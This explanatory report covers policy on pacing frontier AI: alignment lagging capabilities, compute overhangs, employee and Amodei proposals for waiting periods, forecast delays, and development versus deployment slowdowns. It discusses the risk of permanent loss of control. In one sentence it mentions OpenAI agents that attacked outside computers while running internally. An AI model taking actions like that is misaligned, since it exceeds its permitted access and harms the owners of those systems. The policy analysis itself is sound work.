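In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers hadn't solved this generalization problem by then, even for models that people could still study and correct.

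Neither source gives a rate at which alignment work lowers the risk of catastrophe. The models by Binder, Bostrom and Gan all depend on this rate, but nobody has measured it, so Amodei's hope for an extra year or two is a judgment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues instead that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the research.

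AI assistance could leave alignment work behind if it speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose superintelligence and a reliable way to align it each need ten more years of work by human researchers. If AI makes both kinds of work five times as fast, both finish in two years. If it makes capabilities research five times as fast but alignment work only twice as fast, superintelligence is ready in two years and the alignment method in five. Developers would then have to wait three years for the alignment method, whereas without AI assistance both would have been ready at the same time.

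Alignment work could well lag in this way, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly elsewhere. In ronbodkin's (2026) forecasting model in *AI Takeoff*, AI gets better at judging whether a measured gain reflects real value only a sixth as fast as it improves at an easier kind of research judgment. This slower improvement moves the forecast for AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

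The forecast is about general AI research, but weak judgment would probably affect alignment work more, since so much of that work depends on telling real improvements from apparent ones. Weak judgment would then delay capabilities by 20 months while also making AI less useful for alignment. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Could a pause make later progress more abrupt?

Computing power and better algorithms can accumulate while developers pause, so progress may be faster once they resume. Writers on AI call this accumulation an overhang.

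Suppose the computing power available for training triples each year, and superintelligence needs 27 times today's amount. Without a pause, it arrives in three years. If a government bans larger training runs for two years but companies keep installing chips at the same rate, they will have nine times today's computing power when the ban ends. They then need only one more year to reach superintelligence, so it arrives on the same date, but people have had one year instead of three to learn from increasingly capable systems.

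Critics of this argument point out that companies buy many of these chips because they expect to train and sell better models. If a ban reduced growth in computing power to 50 percent a year while it lasted, superintelligence would arrive after about 4.3 years, 2.3 of them after the ban ended. The takeoff would still be somewhat faster than without a ban, but people would gain more than a year overall. A government could slow the takeoff further by gradually raising the limit on training runs.

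The overhang argument has little historical support. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for earlier technologies that had caught up quickly after a pause, and found no clear example. But few technologies depend as heavily as AI on a resource that keeps improving during a pause.

An overhang can also form when developers hold back a model they have already trained. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) favours requiring developers to test new models for a minimum period before using them internally, while letting training continue. One reason is that delaying training would let unused algorithmic improvements accumulate. Holding back trained models still lets unused ability accumulate, but safety researchers can study those models in the meantime.

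Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, more of the work may become military. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which Bostrom thinks would lose enormous benefits. He worries less about a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

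### What people inside AI companies want

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. At least 1,386 people eventually signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were concerned that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that governments could not yet check whether others were slowing down too.

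Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could also block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

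Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company paused model launches and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

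Two groups of forecasters have estimated how much time these waiting periods would gain:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two estimates are medians from Lifland and the AI Futures Project. The last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation.

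The 14-day wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up, but slowly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before the critical point. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be only twelve weeks.

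Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay gains even less time, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the later training run produces a better system. The delay would matter even less if it fell in a natural gap between training runs, as a commenter suspected under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But better security for the weights would be valuable even if the delay gained no time.

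Gan's scenario gives a rough estimate of how much these delays would reduce risk. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a 126-day pause at the start would lower the chance of permanent loss of control from 75 percent to a little over 60 percent. A delay of two or three days would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would lower it far more, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that time.

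Competition limits how much longer the waits could be. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that delayed superintelligence by four months on its own could lose its lead to another US company. If a law imposed that delay on every US company, they would probably stay ahead of China, but not if the delay were two years. Lifland therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

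Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic contributes to the competition it wants to restrain, because its attempt to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products do, to government approvals.

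The charge is more plausible for some proposals than for others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A waiting period mainly restrains whoever has the most capable model and gives competitors time to catch up. Liability alone can deter harm that a company could afford to pay for, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

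### Slowing development or slowing deployment

Anthropic's training delay, its pause on launches and its 14-day wait slow different activities, so they reduce different harms. Governments can also slow adoption, for example through taxes or liability rules:

| What slows down | Harm it mainly reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | Systems arriving before anyone can align or govern them | Misuse of existing models, and job losses from them |
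| Using new models for AI research | Progress accelerating beyond human control | Misuse and theft of existing models |
| Releasing models to the public | Misuse by customers, and sudden job losses | Loss of control or theft inside the company |
| Adoption by firms | Congestion among displaced workers | Most risks of catastrophe |

Slowing public release does little to reduce the danger from systems a company runs internally. The OpenAI agents did not need to be in a public product to attack outside computers. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a much stronger one while customers saw no change.

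For workers, the speed of adoption matters more than when a system first exists. If a 60-day wait postpones white-collar automation by four months, workers get a little more time to save and retrain, but employers may lay them off just as quickly once automation starts. A temporary tax on adoption could spread out the layoffs and, as Lehr and Restrepo found, would waste less than slowing improvements in the technology. But the tax would give alignment researchers little extra time, unless lower sales made developers invest less in new models.

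A government could therefore combine a pause in development for safety with slower adoption for workers. It would have to end the pause carefully. If a company held back its models for two years and then released only the newest, firms could receive two years of progress in one day and dismiss many people at once. Releasing safer, weaker models in stages would spread out the job losses and let people learn from those models before the strongest one came into use.
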